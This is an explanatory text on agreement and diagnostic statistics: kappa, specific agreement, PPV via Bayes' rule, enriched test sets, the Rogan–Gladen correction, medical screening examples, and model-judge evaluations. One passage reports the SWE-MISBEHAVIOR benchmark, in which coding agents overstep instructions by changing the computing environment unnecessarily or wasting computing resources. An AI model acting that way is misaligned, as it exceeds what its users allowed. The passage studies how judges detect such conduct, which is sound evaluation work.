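Cohen designed kappa for comparing two judges when nobody knows who is right. Sensitivity and specificity cannot be calculated in that setting, and a coefficient should not depend on which judge comes first. Delgado and Tibau note that kappa has this symmetry.

Kappa treats the two sets of labels alike, which discards information when one set is a reference standard. If the invented classifier's counts of missed positives and false alarms were swapped, it would find 80 positives, miss 495 and raise 20 false alarms. Kappa would still be 0.22, but sensitivity would drop from 80% to 13.9%. An evaluator who has a reference standard can report sensitivity and specificity directly, and a reader can calculate kappa from those and the prevalence.

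Even without a reference standard, agreement between two raters can be reported as more than one number. De Vet and colleagues recommend the proportion of specific agreement, which is calculated separately for "yes" and "no". Agreement on "yes" is twice the number of joint "yes" answers divided by the total number of "yes" answers from both raters, which is the same formula as F1. The skewed raters above agree 91% on "yes" but only 40% on "no", while the balanced raters agree 84% and 86%. The separate figures show that the skewed raters' problem is with "no" answers. Their kappa of 0.32 only suggests that there is a problem, and their raw agreement of 85% obscures it.

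Neither kappa nor specific agreement can show that the raters are right, since two people with the same misconception will agree with each other.

### Kappa in studies of model judges

A model judge is a language model that grades the output of other models. Researchers usually validate it against human labels, and it can look fit for use or not depending on whether they report raw agreement or kappa.

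Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where a judge decides which of two answers is better or calls a tie, raw agreement with the human labels was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting a chance-corrected figure as the main result.

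The choice between raw agreement and kappa can change which judge looks better. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 ranks sixth of the 21 judges by raw agreement and thirteenth by kappa.

Chance agreement cannot explain most of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement there at about one third and say that 85% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, a gap of about 37 points. With their inputs, the formula gives (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.78, a gap of only 7 points. Their raw figure excludes every pair that the human raters called a tie, but their kappa apparently includes those pairs, so the two numbers describe different sets of cases. MT-Bench's balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues attribute the large gap to those labels raising it.

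The arithmetic works much better on RewardBench, which has two possible answers in random order. Chance agreement is about one half, so the gap should be close to the judge's error rate. That rate averages 9%, not far from the 10 points the study found.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) measures agreement on data where one label dominates, although its benchmarks do not involve rare events. Two people checked 200 pairs of answers that were supposed to be equivalent in content and agreed on 184. The paper reports a PABAK of 0.84 and an AC1 of 0.92, and explains that it leaves out kappa because kappa drops sharply when one label is very common.

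In 183 of those 184 agreements, both people had called the pair equivalent. At least one of them had doubts about each of the other 17 pairs, and they agreed on only one of these. With just two labels, "equivalent" and "not equivalent", kappa would be between 0.07 and 0.10. The study needed to confirm that most pairs were equivalent, and agreement on 183 out of 200 is good evidence of that. The same result would be poor evidence that either person could reliably spot a pair that was not equivalent.

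In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their instructions, the task is to detect the exceptions. Three annotators labeled 200 agent runs, and Do and colleagues compared three model judges with the annotators' majority vote. Two of the violations, changing the computing environment unnecessarily and wasting computing resources, were rare. On both, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the annotators 98% of the time but had a kappa of −0.01.

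Do and colleagues attribute the near-zero kappas to the prevalence paradox, in which a few disagreements on rare positives make kappa low even though raw agreement is high. They also found that disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs. They describe the agreement on these two criteria as strong. They chose Gemini-3-Flash as the benchmark's main judge because it had the highest average raw agreement.

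The published figures say more about the judges than that. Agreement of 98% on 200 runs leaves four disagreements, and if Claude and the annotators had both flagged even one of the same runs, kappa would have been above 0.3. So they had no violation in common. Assuming that all the figures come from the same 200 labels, only one set of counts fits the agreement rates and kappas of all three judges:

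| Criterion | Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Violations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5% | −0.01 | 0 of 1 | 14 |
| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0 of 1 | 3 |
| Environment | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.0% | −0.01 | 0 of 1 | 51 |
| Resources | Gemini-3-Flash | 93.5% | −0.02 | 0 of 3 | 10 |
| Resources | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0 of 3 | 1 |
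| Resources | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 0.01 | 2 of 3 | 103 |

A judge that never reported a violation would have agreed with the annotators on 99.5% of runs for the first criterion and 98.5% for the second, more than any of the three models did. DeepSeek had the lowest agreement and was the only model to find any violations, but it flagged more than half of all runs for wasting resources and did about as well as random guessing.

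The kappas should be near zero, since these labels don't show whether the judges can recognize a violation. One positive case, or three, is far too few to estimate sensitivity. The false alarm rates are more informative because they are based on almost 200 negative runs. Gemini reported environment violations in 7% of the runs, and the annotators found them in 0.5%.

Kappa clearly separated the judges on a more common fault, failing to read the right files. Claude and DeepSeek each agreed with the annotators on 85% of runs, but their kappas were 0.08 and −0.01. A judge that always gave the more common answer would have scored about the same. Gemini agreed on 96.5% of runs and had a kappa of 0.85.

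## Working out what a positive result means

Accuracy and kappa measure how good a whole set of labels is, but someone who has to act on a single positive result needs the probability that it is right. That probability is the PPV within a test set, and can be calculated with Bayes' rule for a case from anywhere else. Bayes' rule starts from the prior probability (the probability of the condition before the result is known) and gives the posterior probability, which takes the result into account. Medical writers usually call these the pre-test and post-test probabilities.

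### From counts to a formula

In counts, the invented classifier's PPV was 80 / (80 + 495), or 13.9%. Shares of the whole group can replace the counts. True positives make up prevalence × sensitivity, or 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. False positives make up (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity), or 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. The PPV is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

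That is 0.008 / 0.0575, which is again 13.9%. Monaghan and colleagues give this formula along with the matching one for a negative result:

NPV = [specificity × (1 − prevalence)] / [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

With the same numbers, the NPV is 0.9405 / 0.9425, or 99.8%.

### The same rule in odds

Odds make the calculation short enough to do mentally. A probability of 1% equals odds of 1 to 99, meaning one case with the condition for every 99 without it. Dividing the first number by the sum of both turns odds back into a probability.

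Among flagged cases, the odds of having the condition are the true positives divided by the false positives:

(prevalence × sensitivity) / [(1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate]

This splits into two factors. Prevalence divided by one minus prevalence is the prior odds. Sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate is the likelihood ratio of a positive result, which is how many times more common a positive result is among positive cases than among negative ones. So:

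posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The hypothetical classifier's likelihood ratio for a positive result is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. A positive result therefore raises the odds of the event from 1 to 99 to 16 to 99, so the probability that the result is correct is 16 / 115, or 13.9%.

A negative result has its own likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. Here it is 0.20 / 0.95, or 0.21, so a negative result cuts the odds to about a fifth of their previous value. The table shows the effect of both ratios at four prevalences.

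| Prevalence | Prior odds | Odds after a positive | Probability after a positive (PPV) | Probability after a negative (1 − NPV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 17% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 16 to 9 | 64% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 16 to 99 | 14% | 0.21% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 16 to 999 | 1.6% | 0.02% |

OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that prevalence, a classifier with these error rates would be right in about one of every 626 alarms.

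A shortcut for rare conditions is to multiply the prior probability itself by the likelihood ratio. At a prevalence of 0.1% this gives 1.6%, which is correct to one decimal place. At 1% it gives 16%, which is a little too high, and at 10% it gives 160%, which is impossible.

The likelihood ratio also shows which error rate to work on. If the invented classifier found every positive, its likelihood ratio would rise only from 16 to 20, and its PPV at 1% prevalence only from 13.9% to 16.8%. If it instead cut its false-positive rate from 5% to 1%, the ratio would be 80 and the PPV 44.7%. For a rare condition, most of the possible gain in PPV comes from reducing false positives, because the false-positive rate can keep shrinking after sensitivity has reached its limit of 100%.

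*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats an example that Germany's public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, used to explain rapid coronavirus tests. The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, so its likelihood ratio is 40. The PPV is 2.0% when 5 people in 10,000 are infected and 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000 are infected.

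### The Apple Watch alert for high blood pressure

In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared an Apple Watch feature that warns people who may have high blood pressure (hypertension) without knowing it. The watch's optical sensor records changes in blood volume under the skin, not blood pressure itself, and software gives each recording a risk score. The software averages the scores over 30 days and sends an alert if the average passes a threshold, which Apple (2025) set to favor high specificity.

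Apple tested the feature on adults with no diagnosis of hypertension. They wore the watch for 30 days and took their blood pressure twice a day with an ordinary arm cuff. Those whose cuff readings averaged at least 130 systolic or 80 diastolic counted as having hypertension. Of the 2,229 people who enrolled, 1,863 provided enough data:

| | Hypertension | No hypertension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
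| Alert | 241 | 99 | 340 |
| No alert | 344 | 1,179 | 1,523 |
| Total | 585 | 1,278 | 1,863 |

Sensitivity is 241 / 585, or 41.2%, and specificity is 1,179 / 1,278, or 92.3%. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) gives the sensitivity count as 214 of 585, which would be 36.6%, but two digits seem to be transposed. Lin's likelihood ratios, 5.35 for an alert and 0.64 for no alert, fit a count of 241.

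The PPV in the study was 241 / 340, or 70.9%. It was this high, despite a likelihood ratio of only 5.35, because 31.4% of the participants had hypertension. The FDA (2025) clearance summary compares the feature with Viz HCM, software that screens electrocardiograms for a rare thickening of the heart muscle. Viz HCM has a sensitivity of 68.4% and a specificity of 99.1%, so its likelihood ratio is about 76, roughly 14 times that of the watch. But its PPV is only 13.7%, because just 2 people in 1,000 have the heart condition.

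A research letter in the medical journal JAMA in February 2026, by Jordana Cohen and colleagues, estimated what the watch's alert would mean for different groups of Americans. They took prevalence from a national health survey, using 3,983 participants who matched the feature's intended users: people aged 22 or over who were not pregnant and did not know of any hypertension. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) reports the results for four groups:

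| Group | Probability of hypertension before | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 36% | 75% | 26% |

We can get the same figures by counting people. Of 1,000 adults under 30, about 140 have undiagnosed hypertension, and the watch alerts 58 of them. It also alerts 66 of the 860 who do not have it, so 58 of the 124 alerts are right, or 47%. Of 1,000 adults aged 60 or over, 450 have hypertension. The watch alerts 185 of them and 42 of the other 550, so 185 of the 227 alerts are right, or 81%. The older group has fewer false alerts because it has fewer people without hypertension.

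Cohen and colleagues modelled these probabilities by combining Apple's error rates with the survey's prevalences. Nobody followed people who had received an alert to see how many had hypertension. The model uses the same two error rates for every group, although the FDA summary reports lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60.

The absence of an alert is much less informative than an alert. HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance* gives the letter's estimates for all eligible adults as a PPV of 69.1% and an NPV of 79%. Those figures imply that about 30% of the group has undiagnosed hypertension, so someone who never wore the watch would have about a 70% chance of not having it. A month without an alert raises that chance to 79%. Someone aged 60 or over who gets no alert still has a one-in-three chance of hypertension. Cohen told MedTech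 Dive that the absence of an alert "provides limited reassurance" and that measurement with a cuff "remains essential".

### Whose prior to use

The same alert means a 47% chance of having the condition for one person and an 81% chance for another because their priors differ. Choosing the prior is often harder than doing the arithmetic. For example, a 25-year-old Black American belongs to two rows of the table above, one giving 75% and the other 47%. The right prior for this person is the prevalence among young Black adults, which neither row uses.

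Ideally, the prior comes from people who match the person tested on every known factor that affects the risk, but each added factor leaves fewer people to estimate it from. The survey's 14% for adults under 30 already has a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 17%, and the resulting posterior of 47% has one from 39% to 56%. When there is no reliable figure for a narrow group, it is better to calculate the posterior for both a low and a high prior and report both results. The share of positives in a classifier's test set is seldom a suitable prior, because evaluators often add positives on purpose.

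A patient who comes to a doctor with symptoms has a different prior from someone who attends routine screening. Suppose that 1% of people at screening have the disease but 30% of those with a certain symptom do. A positive result from the invented classifier means 13.9% for the first group. For the second, prior odds of 3 to 7 become 48 to 7, or 87%. A negative result leaves a risk of 0.2% after screening but 8% for a patient with the symptom. (This assumes that the likelihood ratios are the same in both groups, which is not always true.)

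Even a patient in pain can have a low prior. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, a 2026 study, gives the example of a suspected fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. The probability of a fracture before the scan is 5%, and the scan is 85% sensitive and 75% specific. A positive scan therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3.4 and raises the probability only to about 15%.

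Doctors who estimate the prior themselves often set it too high. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021) reports a survey of practitioners at outpatient clinics in eight US states, who judged four common scenarios. They overestimated the probability of disease both before and after the test. According to the Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds*, they put the probability of breast cancer at 50% for a healthy 45-year-old woman with a positive mammogram, when the actual probability is below 10%.

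*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* offers another explanation for the high estimates. Missing a disease is usually worse than treating someone unnecessarily, and doctors may have raised their stated probabilities to allow for this. If so, their estimates partly reflected a judgment about what to do. Bayes' rule needs a prior without that allowance. With a likelihood ratio of 16, raising the prior from 1% to 5% raises the probability of disease after a positive result from 14% to 46%.

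### What a second positive adds

After one positive result, the posterior odds become the prior odds for the next test. If the person tests positive again on a test with the same error rates, the odds of 16 to 99 become 256 to 99, a probability of 72%. If the second result is negative, the probability falls to 3.3%.

The 72% figure assumes that the two tests make their errors independently, meaning that among people with the same true state, the first result does not help to predict the second. Under this assumption, the second test flags 80% of the 80 true positives and 5% of the 495 false positives, which leaves 64 true positives and about 25 false ones.

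If the errors are not independent, the likelihood ratio for the second test has to come from people who have already tested positive once. It is the share of true positives who test positive again, divided by the share of false positives who do. The table shows how much this can matter. Its middle row assumes that 90% of the true positives and 50% of the false positives test positive a second time.

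| Errors of the two tests | True alarms left | False alarms left | Likelihood ratio of the second positive | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 25 | 16 | 72% |
| Partly shared | 72 | 248 | 1.8 | 23% |
| Identical | 80 | 495 | 1 | 13.9% |

The bottom row is the case where someone runs the same program twice on the same data. Every error repeats, so the second positive adds no information.

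The Apple Watch appears to give many of its false hypertension alerts to the same people. The FDA summary describes a two-year study in which 187 people without hypertension went through six separate 30-day periods. After adjustment for differences from the main study, 86.4% of them never received an alert. If false alerts occurred at random, with a 7.7% chance in each period, only about 62% (0.923⁶) would have avoided one. So about 14% of the group had at least one false alert, rather than 38%, and most of them had their first in the first month. If the rate in each period stayed near 7.7%, those people must have averaged about three false alerts each.

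Apple's results suggest that many of these people have elevated blood pressure, just below the limit for hypertension. Of the 99 false alerts in the main study, 53 went to the 308 participants with elevated blood pressure and 46 to the 970 with normal blood pressure. Someone whose pressure is a little under the limit this month will probably be a little under it next month too, and the watch is likely to give another false alert.

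A different kind of test is therefore more useful than a second alert. Adam Bress, the JAMA letter's senior author, advises doctors to follow up an alert with a careful cuff measurement in the office and then consider measurements taken elsewhere. Even a cuff measurement may be wrong for some of the same people, since a single reading can easily go over the limit in someone whose blood pressure is close to it.

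### How people misjudge a positive result

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues told a group of physicians that a disease had a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and that a test for it had a false-positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease, if nothing is known about their symptoms. The answer is about 2%. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% of the physicians gave this answer and 45% said 95%.

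The question leaves out the sensitivity. If the test finds every case, its likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.05 = 20, and odds of 1 to 999 become 20 to 999, a probability of 2.0%. A lower sensitivity would make that probability lower. The common answer of 95% is the specificity, which the physicians apparently mistook for the PPV.

Manrai and colleagues repeated the question at one hospital and published the results in 2014. Greenspun (2015), in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, reports that 14 of 61 people, or 23%, gave the right answer and 27 said 95%. Seniority made little difference, as only six of the 25 attending physicians, the fully qualified doctors in charge of patients, got it right, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. Greenspun sees no improvement since the first study, and with only 61 answers, the difference between 18% in that study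 and 23% in this one is too small to show any.

Hefter and colleagues gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students in psychology and medicine, this time with the sensitivity included. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of the answers were wrong. On average, participants rated themselves more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The 19 specialists and senior physicians did better than the 11 residents, but both groups were small.

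All of these problems stated the rates as percentages or fractions. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) tested whether counts would be easier. One of its 15 problems concerned mammograms. In the percentage version, 1% of women have breast cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of those without. In the count version, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990.

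Both versions give 7.8%, but the counts need only one addition and one division, 8 / (8 + 95). The 8 and the 95 already reflect the prevalence, so a person who ignores it will still get the right answer. With percentages, that person first has to multiply each rate by the size of its group.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested 60 students in Salzburg who did not know Bayes' rule. They counted an answer as correct only if both the number and the written working were right. The students solved 16% of the problems stated in percentages and 46% of those stated in counts. Two common mistakes with percentages were to answer with the prevalence multiplied by the sensitivity, and to answer with the sensitivity alone.

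Counts have also helped doctors. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced physicians received percentages for a bowel cancer test. Their estimates of the probability of cancer after a positive result ranged from 1% to 99%. Another 24 physicians received counts, and 16 of them found the correct answer of 1 in 20. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a separate study of 160 gynecologists, 21% of whom solved a mammogram problem given in percentages. After they were trained to turn percentages into counts, 87% could solve it.

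Researchers disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggest that the human mind evolved to learn from events one at a time, and so handles counts better than percentages. Others argue that counts help because they make it clear which groups contain which. Johnson and Tubau point out that both sides agree that counts help only if they all come from a single starting group. "80 of 100 sick people and 5 of 100 healthy people" is hardly better than 80% and 5%, because using 100 for both groups leaves out how much larger the healthy group is. The invented classifier's counts, 80 of 100 and 495 of 9,900, meet the condition because they come from a single group of 10,000.

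In some studies, part of the improvement may have causes other than the use of counts. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby restated the Casscells question in counts, 72% of their participants answered correctly, compared with 18% of the physicians who were asked the original question. But their version also stated that the test detects every case of the disease, which the original had left out, and they asked different people.

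Across many studies the benefit is smaller. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved such problems when given counts and 4% when given probabilities. In their own experiment, many of those who received counts converted them to probabilities before starting, and so lost the advantage.

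Counts also become awkward when there is a second test, because the solver has to turn its results back into rates before applying them to the people who tested positive the first time. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) had 329 medical and psychology students solve problems both with counts and with odds and likelihood ratios. For one positive result, 36.2% were right with counts and 21.6% with odds. For two positives in a row, with independent errors, 4.9% were right with counts and 10.6% with odds. The most common mistake with two positives, in either form, was to give the same answer as for one.

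## Recomputing precision for the population of use

Bayes' rule also gives a classifier's precision in the population where people will use it, with the prevalence there as the prior. Most published precision figures describe a test set, and for rare events, positives are usually far more common in the test set than in that population.

### Why evaluators enrich test sets

A test set is enriched if positives are more common in it than in the population of use. Researchers enrich test sets mainly because labeling a random sample large enough to contain many positives is expensive. Searching hospital records for confirmed diagnoses, for example, yields positives much faster.

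Some evaluators also select for difficulty. OpenAI tests its models on sets of more than 1,000 mental health conversations, chosen because they are likely to draw out bad responses. It says such conversations are too rare in real traffic to rely on usage data alone, and that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

Enriching a test set with positives raises precision but does not change sensitivity or the false-positive rate, provided the added positives resemble those in real use. Norén, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, name two sources of undue optimism about rare-event classifiers: unrealistic class balance and a lack of difficult positives. Recalculating precision corrects for the first but not the second, which inflates the measured sensitivity.

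F1 rises with prevalence for almost any classifier, so the F1 a model reaches on a balanced subset is informative, but the increase from its F1 on the original data is not. *Temporal and Behaviour-Aware Multimodal Modelling for Hour-Ahead Hypoglycaemia Prediction During Ramadan Fasting* tests models that predict low blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes. Low blood sugar occurred in about 4% of the test cases. On a subset with equal numbers of both classes, recall stayed stable and F1 rose markedly for every model. The paper takes this as a sign that the models had learned robust decision boundaries, but the F1 of a coin toss would also rise, from 0.07 to 0.50, on the same two sets.

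### The calculation

Precision in use takes four steps:

1. Take the sensitivity and the false-positive rate from the test set, at the threshold that will apply in use.
2. Find the prevalence in the population of use, counted in the same units as the error rates (images, patients, messages).
3. Put the three numbers into the formula for PPV.
4. Repeat the calculation for the range of values that the data allow for each number.

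Some papers report only a PPV and the size of each class. That is enough, because enrichment changes the prior odds and leaves the likelihood ratio as it was:

odds that an alarm is right in use = odds in the test set × (prior odds in use / prior odds in the test set)

On the balanced test set, the invented classifier raises 80 true alarms and 5 false ones, so the odds that an alarm is true are 16 to 1. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds are 99 times lower, or 16 to 99.

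For the fourth step, the likelihood ratio has a convenient standard error on the logarithmic scale:

standard error of ln(likelihood ratio) = √[(1 − sensitivity) / true positives + specificity / false positives]

With 80 true positives and 495 false positives, the standard error of the log likelihood ratio is √(0.20/80 + 0.95/495), or 0.066. Dividing and multiplying the likelihood ratio of 16 by e^(1.96 × 0.066) gives a 95% interval of 14.0 to 18.2, which corresponds to a PPV of 12.4% to 15.5% at 1% prevalence. The balanced test set has only five false positives, so the standard error rises to 0.44 and the 95% intervals widen to 6.8 to 38 for the likelihood ratio and 6% to 28% for the PPV.

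Both test sets have 100 positives, so the difference comes entirely from the number of negatives. Negatives are usually easy to collect, and an enriched test set can include thousands of them.

A simulation can replace the formula. It draws many plausible values for sensitivity, the false-positive rate and prevalence, computes a PPV from each draw and reports the middle 95% of the results.

### The RARE25 challenge

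Barrett's esophagus is a change in the lining of the lower esophagus that develops with chronic acid reflux and can lead to cancer. Patients have regular endoscopies so that doctors can find early neoplasia (abnormal growth that is or may become cancer) while they can still treat it through the endoscope. Well under 1% of patients without precancerous changes develop cancer each year, so nearly all the images from these examinations are normal.

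*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to detect early neoplasia in such images. Eleven teams submitted classifiers, and the organizers ran them on a hidden test set of 23,176 normal and 3,232 neoplastic images. They collected some of the images by taking patients' names from pathology reports and searching an archive for them. They ranked the teams by PPV at 90% recall, which is the precision at the threshold where a classifier finds 90% of the neoplastic images.

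The organizers computed this figure on the full test set and on 1,000 resampled versions. Each version kept every normal image but drew only one neoplastic image for every 100 normal ones, the ratio the organizers expected in routine surveillance. The leading team, from the German Cancer Research Center, had a PPV of 0.320 on the full set and a median PPV of 0.035 across the resampled versions.

The first figure is enough to predict the second. Ninety percent of 3,232 is 2,909 true alarms. If these are 32.0% of all alarms, there are 6,181 false ones, which is 26.7% of the normal images. The resampled sets have the same normal images and therefore about the same false alarms, but only 232 neoplastic images:

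| | Full test set | 100 normal images per neoplastic one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 23,176 | 23,176 |
| Neoplastic images | 3,232 | 232 |
| Prevalence | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| True alarms (90%) | 2,909 | 209 |
| False alarms (26.7%) | 6,181 | 6,181 |
| PPV from these counts | 32.0% | 3.3% |
| PPV reported | 32.0% | 3.5% |

The predicted precision of 3.3% is close to the reported 3.5%, which would need a false-positive rate of about 25%. The small gap probably arises because each resampled set has its own threshold for 90% recall, and that threshold depends on the scores of only 232 neoplastic images.

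So the number of false alarms per true alarm rises from about two to about 28. The classifier's likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.267, or 3.4, on both sets.

The full test set is itself enriched, with neoplastic images making up 12.2% of it, about twelve times the share the organizers expected in practice. Yet Jaspers and colleagues write that they sampled it to reflect the low prevalence of routine surveillance, and call it "prevalence-representative". The resampled sets suggest that about one alarm in 29 would be correct in a clinic, but a reader who relied on that description would expect one in three.

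The high prevalence also makes the weaker entries look better than they are. On the full set, the leading team's PPV was 52% higher than the fifth-ranked team's, which was 50% higher than the tenth's. The tenth team's PPV was therefore about 14%, slightly above the 12.2% that random flagging would achieve. At a prevalence of 1%, about 1.2% of its alarms would be correct.

### Finding the prevalence of use

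The direct way to find the prevalence is to label a random sample from the population of use. If 10 of 1,000 random cases are positive, the prevalence is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. When the uncertainty in the likelihood ratio is included too, the invented classifier's PPV could be anywhere from 8% to 23%, a much wider range than the 12.4% to 15.5% for a prevalence of exactly 1%.

Using existing records avoids the labeling, but the records can be incomplete. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* used 2,036,489 patient records from UK primary care and treated the recorded diagnoses as the ground truth. Many people with a rare disease are undiagnosed, so counting recorded diagnoses can understate the prevalence. Precision can also look too low, because an undiagnosed patient whom the algorithm correctly flags is counted as a false positive.

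The unit of counting also matters. Suppose a detector reads messages one at a time and wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. If a typical user sends 50 messages a week and the errors are independent, the detector will wrongly flag about one harmless user in 2,000 each week. Its false-positive rate is 0.001% per message but 0.05% per user per week, and a calculation that uses the prevalence among users should use the per-user rate.

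### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Evaluators can also run the classifier on the population of use and work back from the share of cases it flags. That share consists of true and false positives:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Rearranged, this is the false-positive rate plus prevalence × J. Solving for prevalence gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

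prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / J

The invented classifier flags 5.75% of cases when the prevalence is 1%. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 5% leaves 0.75%, and dividing that by J, which is 0.75, recovers the prevalence of 1%. The uncorrected share is almost six times the true prevalence.

For a very rare condition, the result depends on a small difference between two small numbers. Suppose 0.07% of people have a condition and a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million people, it finds 560 of the 700 who have the condition and wrongly flags 999 others, so it flags about 0.16% of people. The table shows the result of correcting this share when the evaluator uses the wrong value for one of the error rates.

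| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.070% |
| 70% | 99.9% | 0.080% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.062% |
| 80% | 99.95% | 0.133% |
| 80% | 99.85% | 0.007% |
| 80% | 99.8% | −0.055% |

The first row uses the correct error rates. An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity changes the estimate by less than a sixth. Assuming a specificity of 99.85% instead of the correct 99.9% makes the estimate almost ten times too low, and assuming 99.8% makes it negative. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), which studies Bayesian models for the same task, calls specificity the limiting factor at low prevalence.

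An evaluator would need about 15,000 labeled negatives to measure a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.05 percentage points. Even then, the prevalence estimate could lie anywhere between 0.007% and 0.13%.

### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

The 0.07% in this example comes from OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of distress or dependence. The last column below applies those percentages to one billion people, since OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly users.

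| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | Users out of one billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, and the message figure for suicide also covers implicit signs. The percentages are almost a year older than the number of users, so the last column gives only a rough sense of scale.

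OpenAI calls these figures its best current estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. A footnote explains that OpenAI has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At that prevalence, this happens with any test that is less than about 99.99% specific. A test with 99.9% sensitivity and specificity flags about ten healthy people for every sick one.

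OpenAI does not report its system's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected the estimates for errors. If 0.07% were the uncorrected share of users flagged and the sensitivity were 80%, the true share would be 0.088% with perfect specificity (875,000 people out of a billion users) and 0.025% with a specificity of 99.95% (250,000 people). With a specificity of 99.93%, the system would flag 0.07% of users even if no user showed these signs.

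### Correcting the verdicts of model judges

Researchers have recently taken up the Rogan–Gladen correction for model judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to the share of answers that a judge marks as correct. They show that the raw share is too high whenever the true share is below this point:

false-positive rate / (false-positive rate + miss rate)

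The raw share of cases labelled positive equals the true prevalence when that prevalence is 75% for a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%, for the invented classifier. Below that prevalence the raw share is too high, so it will nearly always overstate how common a rare event is.

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval. Before some small-sample adjustments, it rests on this variance, where n is the number of cases the judge has rated, m₀ the number of labeled negatives and m₁ the number of labeled positives:

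variance = [flagged share × (1 − flagged share) / n + (1 − prevalence)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + prevalence² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / J²

When the prevalence is near zero, the term for sensitivity is too, and nearly all the uncertainty from labeling comes from the negatives, so the labels should go mostly to negatives. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labels, which gives about eight negatives per positive for the invented classifier.

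Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 labels and runs the invented classifier on an unlimited number of other cases. At a true prevalence of 1%, the prevalence estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points if the labels are divided equally between the classes, and about 1.9 points with the eight-to-one split. Both margins are too wide to distinguish 1% from zero. Using the same 1,000 labels on a random sample would give the interval from 0.5% to 1.8% described above, without the classifier.

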